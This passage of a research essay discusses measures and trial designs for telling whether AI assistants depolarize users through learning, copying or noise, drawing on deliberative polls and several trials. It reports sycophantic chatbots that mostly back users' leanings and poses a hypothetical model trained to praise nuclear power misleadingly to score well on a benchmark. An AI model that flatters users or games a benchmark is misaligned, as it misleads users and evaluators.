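The variance falls from 10 to 2.5 in both cases. When the answers shrink, everyone moves halfway to 5 and nobody passes anyone else. When they reshuffle, B and C end up on the opposite side from where they started.

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, distinguishes the two. For every pair of people, one checks whether the person with the higher answer before still has the higher answer afterward:

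τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs

Four people form six pairs. All six keep their order when the answers shrink, so τ is 6/6, or 1. When the answers reshuffle, four pairs keep their order and two (A and C, B and C) reverse it, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

Uniform shrinking leaves τ at 1. If everyone moves toward a point *c* and their distance from it is multiplied by *k*, an answer *x* becomes *c* + *k*(*x* − *c*), and the difference between any two people is also multiplied by *k*. As long as *k* is above 0, whoever was higher is still higher. Moving everyone by the same amount, or stretching opinions apart by the same factor, also leaves τ at 1.

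Goyal and colleagues calculated τ for two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll covered the governance of virtual worlds in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, which also supplied proposals for DeliberationBench, covered generative AI in four countries. In both, they compared the deliberators with a randomly assigned control group that answered the survey twice but did not deliberate. The table gives the median τ and the median change in variance across questions.

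| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Deliberators had a lower τ than the controls on 97 percent of the questions in 2022 and 93 percent in 2023, but the difference was small. In 2022, about 62 percent of pairs kept their order among the deliberators, compared with 65 percent among the controls. Deliberation also had no uniform effect on disagreement, which grew on more than a third of the questions in 2022.

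A low τ can indicate homogenization as well as mixing, because people who end up with the same answer no longer have an order. Goyal and colleagues break ties by adding a small random number to each person's answers, using the same number before and after. Under this rule, the eight people have an average τ of 0.96 in outcome 1, where everyone moves one point toward the other side, and 0.64 in outcome 2, where each camp becomes uniform. If all eight answered 5, τ would average 0.07, although no two people had switched order. Homogenization probably doesn't explain the 2022 result, since the deliberators' variance fell less than the controls', but an evaluator has to read τ alongside the within-camp variance.

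Copying an assistant can also lower τ if some people copy more than others. Suppose an assistant argues for 2, and one user moves from 8 to 4.4 while another stays at 6. Their order reverses even though the first user only moved toward the assistant's position. A swap test would detect this copying, but τ would not. The DeliberationBench data are public, so researchers could calculate τ for people who discussed policy with a model and compare it with τ for the travel group.

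### Answering the same question twice

Control groups show how much answers change without deliberation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the control group rated a policy on a seven-point scale, watched an unrelated seven-minute video and rated the policy again. The second time, 17.4 percent of them gave a different rating.

Some of this change is regression to the mean. An answer combines a person's usual view with chance influences such as mood or a hasty reading of the question. Suppose 100 people have a usual view of 8 but answer 7 or 9 at random each time. Both those who first answered 9 and those who first answered 7 will average 8 the second time, so the first group will seem to have moderated and the second to have hardened. Nobody's view has changed, and the variance is 1 on both occasions.

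Regression to the mean can therefore mislead researchers who select people for their extreme answers and then see those answers move toward the average. But it does not by itself reduce the spread of a whole group, so it doesn't explain why the controls' variance fell by 6 to 7 percent. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to panel conditioning, a retest effect in which taking the first survey changes how people answer the second. The first survey may prompt people to think about the issue, or they may answer more carefully once they know the questions.

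Evaluators therefore have to subtract the control group's change from the results of deliberative polls, just as they do in experiments with assistants. In the 2023 forum, the control group's variance fell by more than half as much as the deliberators'. In DeliberationBench, the fall of 0.13 in the polls' standard deviation is a simple difference between the first and second surveys. If the standard deviation started near 3, a retest effect of the usual size would account for about 0.1 of that fall. The fall in the party gap is better evidence that deliberation reduced polarization, because random errors largely cancel out in a party's average.

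Goyal and colleagues also measured stance softening, which is the correlation between people's first answers and how much they changed, with the sign reversed. A high value means that people with high answers tended to come down and people with low answers tended to go up. It was slightly higher among deliberators than among controls (0.591 against 0.582 in 2022, and 0.564 against 0.526 in 2023). But if the variance stays the same, this measure equals

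√[(1 − *r*)/2]

where *r* is the ordinary correlation between the first and second answers. Two sets of purely random answers (*r* = 0) would score 0.71. Softening thus rises whenever the second answers resemble the first less closely, so it mostly repeats what the lower τ already showed and adds little evidence that deliberation made people more moderate.

### Carelessness or reconsideration

Careless answers also lower τ. Someone who answers at random will change rank relative to many other participants, and people might answer more carelessly after hours of discussion than controls who only filled in a survey. τ could then be lower among deliberators because they were tired, rather than because they had reconsidered.

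Carelessness makes some of the evidence hard to explain, because it should affect most questions about equally, but the deliberators' variance changed far more than the controls' did, rising on some questions and falling on others. Goyal and colleagues also studied 617 American participants in a third event, for which they could match each group's transcript to its members' answers. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements from 0 (opposed to the proposal under discussion) to 2 (in favour). Groups whose statements were half a point more supportive moved about 0.8 points further in favour on the 0 to 10 scale, a pattern that random ticking would not produce.

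The same pattern appeared, a little more weakly, among people who had said nothing about the proposal. The pattern was stronger in groups that justified their statements more, which suggests that people were responding to reasons and not only to the majority. But a statement counted as justified if it merely included examples or anecdotes, and the event had no control group. People may also have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing materials had already persuaded them.

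A third survey some weeks later would help to distinguish careless answers from changes of mind. The table gives invented correlations between the answers people gave before the discussion, just after it and in the later survey.

| | First and second | Second and third | First and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness in all three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lasting reconsideration | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
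| Carelessness in the second only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the first two surveys is the same in every row, so two surveys can't show what happened. A third survey helps because people's answers will resemble their second ones if they reconsidered, but their first ones if they were merely tired during the second survey. The sociologist David Heise showed in *Separating Reliability and Stability in Test-Retest Correlation* (1969) how to use three surveys to estimate how reliable the answers are. Multiplying each row's first two correlations and dividing by its last gives 0.4 for carelessness throughout and 0.8 for lasting reconsideration. The method assumes that answers are equally reliable each time, so it doesn't suit the bottom row.

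A genuine change of mind that wore off would also produce the bottom row. Asking several questions about each issue would help distinguish this from carelessness, because people who changed their minds, even briefly, should shift on all the questions together, while careless people's answers would contradict one another. Averaging the answers also cancels much of the error. If single answers have a reliability of 0.4, the average of five comparable ones has a reliability of about 0.77. If deliberators still had a lower τ than controls on these averages, carelessness would be a much less likely explanation.

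### Shared reasons without shared conclusions

People can genuinely reconsider their opinions and still reach different conclusions. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, propose meta-consensus as a more realistic aim. People who want different policies can reach it by accepting one another's values as legitimate, finding one another's disputed beliefs credible, or agreeing on what the choice is about.

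Dryzek and Niemeyer illustrate the idea with the Bloomfield Track, a road through a rainforest in northern Australia. Some people put the local community first and wanted to keep the road open. Others put the environment first and wanted to close it. A third group also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road, because they thought tourism would win the forest more supporters. A survey about the road alone would put the third group with the people who put the community first, although they shared their main value with the people who wanted the road closed.

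Before a jury of 12 citizens discussed the road, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. Afterwards, seven favoured closing the road. The option that could beat every other in a two-way vote changed from stabilizing the road in its existing condition to closing it. The jurors therefore moved toward one end of the range of options, which a measure of distance from the midpoint would count as polarization. They also came to see the needs of the community and the environment as less opposed than they had thought.

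In a harder case, gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights took part in a series of meetings in Colorado to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. Neither side changed its values, but they eventually agreed that prevention had to suit people with a range of moral views. Each side accepted measures it disliked, including moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men. Dryzek and Niemeyer note that this did not require either side to respect the other's identity. The two sides' ratings of each other on a feeling thermometer might have stayed low throughout.

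Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, name meta-consensus and "inter-subjective rationality" as the ideal outcomes of deliberation. The latter, also known as intersubjective consistency, means that people who share reasons also share preferences, and that people whose reasons differ disagree about policy to a similar degree. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures it. Before and after a discussion, participants rate some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a few policy options. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates one rank correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the options. As Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives it, the index is

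DRI = 1 − 2 × (average difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign)

Suppose two people's ratings of the considerations have a correlation of −0.7, and so do their policy rankings. They disagree about almost everything, but their DRI is 1 because the two correlations match. If two other people rank the policies almost identically (0.9) but hardly agree on the considerations (0.1), the difference between the correlations is 0.8, so their DRI is −0.6. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes this as a graph in which each pair of people is a point, with agreement on considerations on one axis and agreement on preferences on the other. The closer the points lie to the diagonal, the higher the index.

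If an assistant persuades users to adopt its conclusions but not its reasons, the DRI will tend to fall, so it is useful for detecting that kind of copying. But if everyone adopts both the conclusions and the reasons, all the correlations become 1 and so does the DRI. The index therefore can't distinguish complete homogenization from perfect mutual understanding.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

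Another way to measure shared reasoning is to ask whether people see the options as lying along the same line. Suppose a town must choose between coal, gas and wind power, and residents see this as a choice between cheap, dirty energy and expensive, clean energy. Coal is then at one end of the line, wind at the other and gas in between. A resident's preferences are single-peaked if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it. If wind is her favourite, for example, her preferences are single-peaked only if she ranks gas above coal.

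This matters for voting. If a third of the residents rank coal over gas over wind, a third rank gas over wind over coal, and a third rank wind over coal over gas, then majorities prefer coal to gas, gas to wind and wind to coal, so no option beats both of the others. This can't happen with an odd number of voters who each have a strict, single-peaked ranking along the same line, because the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

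List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured how close groups come to this condition. They found the line that fits the most people's preferences and calculated the share of people it fits. With three options and no ties in anyone's ranking, this share is always at least two thirds.

Across 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, the share rose by an average of 0.10 after deliberation. Participants came to agree more about what they were disagreeing about, but agreement on the best option rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. The share rose by 0.15 among participants who did better on a knowledge test at the end and by 0.05 among the rest. This would be expected if learning was responsible, though better-informed people may differ in other ways. The share did not rise overall on the three issues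 that had already received the most public attention, such as the future of the British monarchy.

A shared line can also exclude reasonable views. A resident who ranks wind first, coal second and gas last may think the town should choose either the cleanest energy or the cheapest, and that gas is neither. An assistant that described every issue as a choice between left and right might bring preferences closer to single-peakedness by making people like her conform. List and colleagues recognize that people can also arrive at single-peaked preferences by taking cues from politicians, which requires much less thought.

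Researchers can check for this by asking people for their reasons. In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* (2002), Joseph Cappella, Vincent Price and Lilach Nir counted the relevant reasons people gave for their own opinion and the reasons they thought others might have for disagreeing. A user who can give three good arguments for a view she rejects has learned something, even if her position hasn't changed.

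Each person can learn to give more reasons while the group as a whole gives fewer different ones. Suppose 100 people can each give two reasons, and together they mention 40 different ones. After talking with the same assistant, each person can give five, but they are all the same five. Each person is better prepared for a debate, but the group has 35 fewer reasons. An evaluator should therefore count the different reasons across the whole group as well as the number each person can give.

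### What these measures have found with AI

Flechtner applied the DRI to AI agents rather than to people who use an assistant. Groups of five agents discussed 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents were polite and justified their claims, and they scored about as high as human deliberators on an automated measure of discussion quality (2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4). But when the agents were told to follow deliberative norms, their DRI rose by only about 0.03 more than when they answered the survey twice without a discussion. In the human assemblies, it rose by about 0.10.

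The agents also started with only about a third of the human participants' diversity, which Flechtner measured as the average distance between two participants' full sets of answers. Diversity fell by about 6 percent in the human assemblies, though part of that drop may be a retest effect, and rose slightly among the agents. Giving the agents personas based on real participants raised their initial diversity above the human level but did not improve their DRI. Simulated users are therefore a poor substitute for real ones in this kind of evaluation. A civil, well-argued conversation is also not proof that its participants have come to share their reasoning.

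Flechtner applies the same reasoning to the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. This shows that the system produced wording acceptable to people with different views, but not whether they had taken one another's reasons into account. Measuring the DRI before and after participants used the system would help show whether they had.

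Li and colleagues used a chatbot to prepare people to deliberate with one another. The 391 groups that completed the experiment each had three Americans (1,173 people in total), who discussed one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some participants talked for seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the control participants watched a video.

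The discussions were of higher quality after the chatbot than after the video (Cohen's *d* = 0.31) or the writing exercise (*d* = 0.27). The quality score included justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to find agreement. The same Google model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the transcripts, so it may have favoured phrasing that participants had picked up from the chatbot. However, Li and colleagues found that Gemma 4's scores agreed well with those of another Google model and with human checks on 108 messages.

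Their results on opinion are more relevant to the comparison with deliberation. Right after the preparation, 30.1 percent of the chatbot's users had changed their answer, compared with 23.0 percent of the writers and 17.4 percent of the controls. But by the end of the discussion, people in all three groups had moved about equally far from their original answers (0.73 to 0.79 points on average), and in the same direction. The chatbot's users had done more of their moving earlier, as one would expect if the chatbot prompted some of the thinking that the discussion would have prompted anyway. If it had pulled people toward a view its answers favored, they would probably have ended up somewhere different from the controls, unless the discussion cancelled the pull.

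During the discussion, the distance between the two group members who disagreed most shrank by 0.56 points when the group had used the chatbot beforehand and by 0.37 points when it had watched the video. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper consensus. They did not measure the DRI or the range of arguments people could give. Either would help show whether members had come to share reasons or had only settled on closer numbers.

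### Whether deliberation deserves to be the standard

The main argument for using deliberation as the standard is that people who disagree about a policy can still agree on a fair way to discuss it. A conservative and a progressive are unlikely to agree on which way an assistant should move its users on taxes, but they might both accept a process in which a representative sample hears both sides, questions rival experts and talks with people who disagree. Participants in deliberative polls also tend to learn a good deal. In the polls List and colleagues studied, scores on factual questions rose by an average of 22 percentage points.

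The process still depends on its organisers, who select the experts and decide which arguments go into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can make these choices from a neutral standpoint. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from researchers with ties to the method. Fishkin, for example, co-wrote the study of single-peakedness.

Discussion can also distort opinion through group pressure. Goyal and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together. They also cite a review of eighty papers, in which about as many reported that deliberation increased polarization as reported that it reduced it. Deliberative polls use mixed groups and balanced materials to try to avoid these problems, so they are a better standard than discussion in general. But they don't reliably narrow opinion either, as the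 2022 forum showed. An assistant that leaves people further apart has therefore not necessarily fallen short of the standard, because deliberation on the same question might have had the same effect.

The standard also goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, one of the subjects on which an assistant's influence matters most, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All their data came from the United States, and they note that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit other traditions, such as Confucian ones.

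The DeliberationBench paper also warns developers not to train models to score well on its benchmark. The benchmark compares only the results of two processes, and people can reach the same result for different reasons. Suppose participants in a poll became more favourable to nuclear power after questioning engineers about safety. A developer could match this shift by training a model to praise nuclear power to every user, even misleadingly. The model would score highly, but its users would have had none of the experience that made the participants' change of mind worth imitating.

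A mismatch isn't proof of harm either. An assistant might give its users a relevant fact that the briefing materials left out, and so move them in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one and treating them as more worrying when the change in opinion would benefit the company that made the model.

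## Combining the measures in one evaluation

An evaluation can determine how an assistant affected its users' opinions only by combining a few measures, because each possible cause produces a different pattern across them.

### Six outcomes and eight measures

The table shows the expected pattern for six things that could happen to a group of users. Each entry is a change relative to a control group that chatted about something other than politics. An arrow shows the direction of the change, 0 means no change, and a question mark means the direction is unclear from theory. The pull is measured with a swap test and rank order with Kendall's τ. The range of reasons is the number of different reasons the whole group gives.

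| Outcome | Rating of own camp | Rating of other camp | Camp gap | Within-camp variance | Rank order | Pull | Accuracy | Range of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer feelings, same disagreement | 0 | ↑ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Informed convergence | ? | ? | ↓ | ? | ↓ | 0 | ↑ | ? |
| Copying the assistant | ? | ? | ↓ | ↓ | ? | ↑ | ? | ↓ |
| Retreat to the midpoint from uncertainty | ? | ? | ↓ | ? | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
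| Entrenchment | ? | ? | ↑ | ? | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |
| Retest noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Informed convergence can either reduce or increase within-camp variance. The variance can fall when members of a camp who had guessed different figures all learn the right one, and it can rise when only half the camp held the mistaken belief and now moves away from the other half. A retreat to the midpoint can also change the variance in either direction. In camp A of the earlier example (0, 2, 2 and 4), the variance rises from 2 to 3.7 if one of the people at 2 jumps to 5, but falls to 1.7 if the person at 0 jumps to 5 instead.

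The arrows for copying apply when the assistant takes roughly the same position with everyone and people move a similar share of the way toward it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants reused their chatbot's words and ideas in advice they wrote themselves, but their own questions had shaped its replies, and the advice did not detectably converge. With only 200 pieces of advice, a moderate loss of variety would have been hard to detect. The participants' reported values also shifted temporarily in the same direction, toward more personal priorities. A shift that everyone shares leaves the gap, the variance and the rank order unchanged, so evaluators should report average answers too.

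The zeros for retest noise hold only if both groups answer equally carefully. If the political conversation makes people answer more erratically, the control group won't show the same inward drift.

The camp gap does most of the sorting. The six outcomes form 15 pairs, and the gap separates 11 of them, because it falls in the three kinds of convergence, rises with entrenchment and stays the same in the other two cases. Three more measures separate the remaining four pairs:

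- The rating of the other camp separates warmer feelings from retest noise.
- The pull separates copying from informed convergence and from a retreat to the midpoint.
- Accuracy separates informed convergence from a retreat to the midpoint.

These four measures are the smallest set that distinguishes every pair of the six outcomes. The other columns mostly distinguish pairs that these four already cover. Within-camp variance distinguishes copying from both warmer feelings and noise. Rank order distinguishes informed convergence from warmer feelings, entrenchment and noise. The range of reasons distinguishes copying from both a retreat and noise. The rating of one's own camp distinguishes no pair.

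Two of these extra measures are still worth including. The first is people's ratings of their own camp, which an evaluator needs to interpret a change in the thermometer difference. The second is within-camp variance, which measures the loss of variety directly. Even an evaluator who has established that users copied an assistant needs it to know how much disagreement was lost.

Accuracy can't be measured on questions of value. The closest substitute is the number of good reasons each person can give for the view they reject, which should rise if people weighed the arguments and stay the same if they only lost confidence. Real groups will also show a mix of outcomes, since some users may learn while others copy. Evaluators can therefore use the pattern of results to identify which processes were at work without assigning everyone to one row.

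### What the existing trials can rule out

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a large trial on decisions instead of political opinions. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after a few minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Participants who leaned the same way formed a camp.

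The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between the camps by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap in the control group. On tasks with a correct answer, errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to make users confident in their leaning, the gap was almost the same as with no chat (−0.03).

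The next table lists what the main trials measured. For each trial, the last column gives the outcomes that the results suggest are not the whole explanation of its findings.

| Trial | Feelings | Positions | Pull | Accuracy | Comparison group | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, first trial | Other side | Camp gap, midpoint distance | Toward one target | No | Chat that affirmed users' views | Warmer feelings, entrenchment, noise |
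| Kim and colleagues | Both sides | Midpoint distance | Agreeing and disagreeing bots | No | Agreeing chat with own party | Copying, noise |
| Hruschka and Appel | Other side | Extremity | No | No | Off-topic chat | Entrenchment, noise |
| Zhu and colleagues | Difference between sides | Shift toward other side | No | No | Essay written alone | Noise |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Average shift | No | Yes | Web search, topics not researched | Warmer feelings, retreat, noise |
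| Hewitt and colleagues | No | Camp gap, total spread | No | No | Off-topic chat | All three kinds of convergence |
| Shu and colleagues | No | Averages by ideology | Opposite framings | No | Wikipedia text | Informed convergence, retreat, noise |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No | Camp gap | No | On objective tasks | No chat | Warmer feelings, retreat, entrenchment, noise |

None of these trials combined all four measures in the smallest set, and none reports within-camp variance, rank order or the range of users' reasons as a main result. The missing measures are the ones most needed to interpret the results. For example, Walter's chatbot brought the camps closer together, but his measures can't distinguish learning from copying or a loss of confidence.

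Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to closing that gap. They argue that participants did not lose confidence, since certainty about their choices rose by 0.14 standard deviations on objective tasks and 0.12 on subjective ones. But greater certainty is weak evidence of learning, because flattery can also produce it. Their more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further and reduced errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. The improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence, but people can also become more accurate by copying a correct answer. Comparing the two versions of the chatbot is not a swap test, because they differed in how much they supported the user's leaning and neither had a fixed side of its own.

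They also checked whether the chatbot had simply made people's choices more random. They found some sign of this on tasks with only two options, where added randomness moves a camp's average toward the middle. On the other tasks, depolarization was not significantly related to how close choices were to the ends of the scale, and randomness would not have made answers more accurate.

DeliberationBench, by contrast, found that the party gap hardly changed after the conversations. The reported *p*-value implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.2 points, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the deliberative polls. Both results may be right, because few people have a settled view on how to forecast an imaginary company's earnings, whereas many Democrats and Republicans have long known what they think about taxes. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may do more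 harm on subjects tied to people's identities.

In the trial by Kim and colleagues, participants' positions did not differ between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, which is evidence against copying. But without an off-topic group, the trial would have missed any entrenchment that was equal in all four kinds of conversation.

### A trial that could decide

A trial could separate all six outcomes by randomly assigning people to three groups. One group chats with an assistant about something unrelated to politics. The other two discuss political issues with versions of the same model that favour opposite sides.

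The control group should have a real conversation, because chatting differs from working alone in more than the topic. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, for example, the essay writers also had no one to talk to. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) instead compared talking to a bot representing the other side with a control conversation about cats and dogs. It also recorded whether participants chose to have a conversation with the other side, which is harder to fake than a rating. The reported correlation implies that people who had talked to the other side's bot were about nine percentage points more likely to make that choice.

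Walter's same-topic control chat suits a test of a persuasive technique. But an assistant's overall effect includes the thinking it prompts, and an off-topic control keeps the effect of that thinking in the measurement.

The two political assistants should be equally polite and talkative, and should give the same facts when asked. They should differ only in the position they defend on questions of value. The experimenter also has to check which positions they actually defended, because chatbots shift toward their users' views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), ordinary conversations moved people only 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than reading static statements did, and the difference was not significant. Yet the distance between user and chatbot narrowed by 1.77 points more than in the control group, mostly because the chatbot moved. An evaluator who measured only that distance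 could conclude that the chatbot had influenced users, when it was mostly users who had influenced the chatbot. Rating the assistant's position at the start and end of each transcript prevents this mistake.

Each issue needs separate questions of fact and value. For a carbon tax, participants might estimate how much it would add to the price of petrol, with payment for accuracy, and then say whether the country should adopt one. Learning should bring both groups' estimates closer to the true figure, while copying should move their answers about adopting the tax further apart. Both can happen in one conversation, and a single question that combines the petrol price with the merits of the tax could not reliably distinguish them.

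Before the conversations, everyone rates both camps, answers the questions, says how certain they are and lists reasons for and against each policy. The experimenter records their camps then and, unlike Walter, keeps people who start at the midpoint. Everyone answers the same questions afterward. To measure the range of reasons, researchers can borrow from studies of writing. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two specialized ones, and measures the diversity of ideas across writers separately from the quality of each person's text.

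A follow-up a month later should look like an unrelated survey, as Walter's did. The original invitation can also hide the study's purpose. Zhu and colleagues told participants they were contributing diverse opinions for training an AI.

The trial should cover several issues, because an effect may appear on some but not others. Kim and colleagues found that disagreement from a member of one's own party reduced hostility on contentious topics such as guns and abortion but not on the economy, the topic people chose most often.

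This design measures how assistants can influence users when they favor one side. To evaluate a product, the evaluator would add a fourth group that uses it without special instructions. Results from the leaning versions would then show how easily the product's users can be swayed, while results from the fourth group would show which opinions the product moves them toward when it is unmodified.

### How many people it would take

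The trial has to be large enough to estimate variance, which is harder to estimate than an average. If the answers from *n* people are roughly normally distributed, the logarithm of their variance has a standard error of about √(2/*n*). Comparing two groups of *n* people doubles the squared error, so the logarithm of the ratio of their variances has a standard error of about 2/√*n*.

A 10 percent fall in variance changes the logarithm by 0.105. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent level, this change must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). So

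*n* = (2.8 × 2 / 0.105)² ≈ 2,800 people per group

The same number applies to within-camp variance if the evaluator pools the camps. To test whether one particular camp has narrowed, the evaluator needs 2,800 members of that camp in each group. The required number is also proportional to the kurtosis of the distribution minus 1. A flat distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, which reduces the number to about 1,100. If most people cluster in the middle and a few sit at the extremes, the evaluator needs more than 2,800.

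Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the average thermometer rating takes about 390 people per group. Detecting a change of the same size in the gap between the two camps takes about 1,600 per group, because the calculation compares four averages, each based on half a group.

Adjusting for people's answers from before the conversation can reduce these sample sizes by removing differences that existed at the start. If people's answers before and after correlate at *r*, the two variances correlate at about *r*², and adjusting for the first variance multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*⁴. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on voice conversations, the control group's answers before and after correlated at 0.94. With that correlation, 620 people per group would be enough.

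Most evaluators are unlikely to see such a saving. The stance-softening figures that Goyal and colleagues report for their control groups imply correlations of only about 0.3 and 0.45, and even at 0.45 the adjustment saves just 4 percent. The common shortcut of subtracting the first variance from the second would raise the number to about 4,500. The correlation will also be lower among people whose conversation changed their minds.

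Asking about more issues usually helps more. If each person discusses *k* issues and their opinions on any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging the results across issues multiplies the required sample by [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²]/*k*. With ten issues and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 0.18, which reduces the required sample to about 510 people per group.

This smaller sample can detect an average effect on those ten issues, but another ten might give a different result. In the 2022 deliberative poll that Goyal and colleagues studied, the change in variance had a standard deviation across questions of 10.1 percentage points among deliberators and 3.4 among controls. Removing the variation also seen among controls leaves real variation with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If an assistant's effects vary as much, conclusions about issues in general need a larger sample, as the table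 shows.

| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| One issue, one survey after the conversation | 2,800 |
| One issue, adjusted for earlier answers (*r* = 0.45) | 2,700 |
| One issue, adjusted for earlier answers (*r* = 0.94) | 620 |
| Ten issues, conclusion limited to those issues | 510 |
| Ten issues, conclusion about issues in general | 1,400 |
| Twenty issues, conclusion about issues in general | 560 |

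With six issues or fewer, the choice of issues alone creates too much uncertainty to support the general conclusion, however many people participate. Ten conversations are a lot for one sitting. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven short chats among their ten tasks, and the median participant took an hour. Spreading the conversations over several weeks would be easier on participants and closer to how they normally use an assistant.

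The trial also needs to recruit extra participants, because some won't return for the follow-up. About 70 percent of Walter's sample returned after a month, as did 82 percent of Kim and colleagues' sample. At a 70 percent return rate, a trial has to start with 2,000 people per group to have 1,400 at the follow-up. Three groups would then require 6,000 people, about 50 percent more than took part in DeliberationBench.

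### One score, a profile or minimum standards

Companies and journalists will want a single number from such a trial. The obvious way to produce one is to convert each measure to a common unit and take a weighted average, called a weighted composite. Suppose two assistants get the following scores, in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean improvement.

| | Warmth toward opponents | Smaller camp gap | Variety within camps | Accuracy | Average |
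|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The averages are equal even though Q has removed much of the disagreement within each camp, because its gains in warmth and on the camp gap offset that loss. Doubling the weight on warmth raises Q's score to 0.16 and puts it ahead, while doubling the weight on variety lowers it to −0.04. The ranking therefore depends on how much variety one would give up for a friendlier public. People disagree about that for political reasons, and a formula hides their disagreement without resolving it.

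A composite score is also a bad target for developers, because a company that trained a model to maximize it would improve whichever measure was easiest to raise and accept losses on the others. Adding user satisfaction to the score, as a company might well want to, would make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that participants were most satisfied after talking with a member of their own party who agreed with them, and those conversations also left hostility highest.

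Expressing the measures in a common unit can mislead if the evaluator divides the gap between camps by the spread of answers after the conversation. If answers become less varied, the gap looks larger even when the camps have not moved apart. Dividing by the control group's spread, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, avoids this.

A profile reports every measure separately with its margin of error. It doesn't give an overall verdict, and a company can advertise its best result and ignore the rest. Evaluators can limit this by publishing, before the trial, the list of measures and the direction they expect each one to change. They should also test for changes in both directions, because expectations can be badly wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict their result, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to push the camps further apart.

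Minimum standards allow an evaluator to reach a verdict without letting a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. For example, an evaluator might require that within-camp variance on value questions fall by less than 10 percent, that the pull on those questions stay below 0.1, and that accuracy not decline. An assistant would get credit for warmer feelings or a smaller gap only if it met all three requirements. The evaluator also needs to set a minimum size for the improvement itself. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that a two-point fall in the thermometer difference reverses about three years of growing hostility in the United States, so two points would be a reasonable minimum.

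The evaluation must require evidence that the assistant does not substantially narrow the range of opinions. If "no significant fall in variance" were enough to pass, the easiest way to pass would be to run a tiny trial. With 100 people per group and identical variances, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 32 percent to a rise of about 48 percent, so the trial would be almost uninformative. The standard should instead require the whole interval to lie above −10 percent. If the true change is zero, a trial needs about 2,800 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of meeting that standard. If there are four independent standards and a harmless assistant has an 80 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all four only 41 percent of the time.

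Any cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. A rigid floor on variance would penalize an assistant for teaching people the right answer, so the floor in the example applies only to questions of value. On questions of fact, lower variance is acceptable if the collective error has fallen too. Even on value questions, people sometimes converge because they heard a good argument, so a result below the floor should lead to an investigation of the reasons people give. Minimum standards, together with a published profile, are a better basis than any composite for deciding whether to release or change an assistant.

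### Effects that spread between people

All of these calculations treat participants as separate individuals, but people talk to one another. A user may repeat an assistant's argument and persuade people who never used the assistant, or friends may talk the user out of it. A trial of individuals measures neither effect. If participants in the control group hear the assistant's arguments from other people, the trial will also underestimate the assistant's influence, because both groups will have moved.

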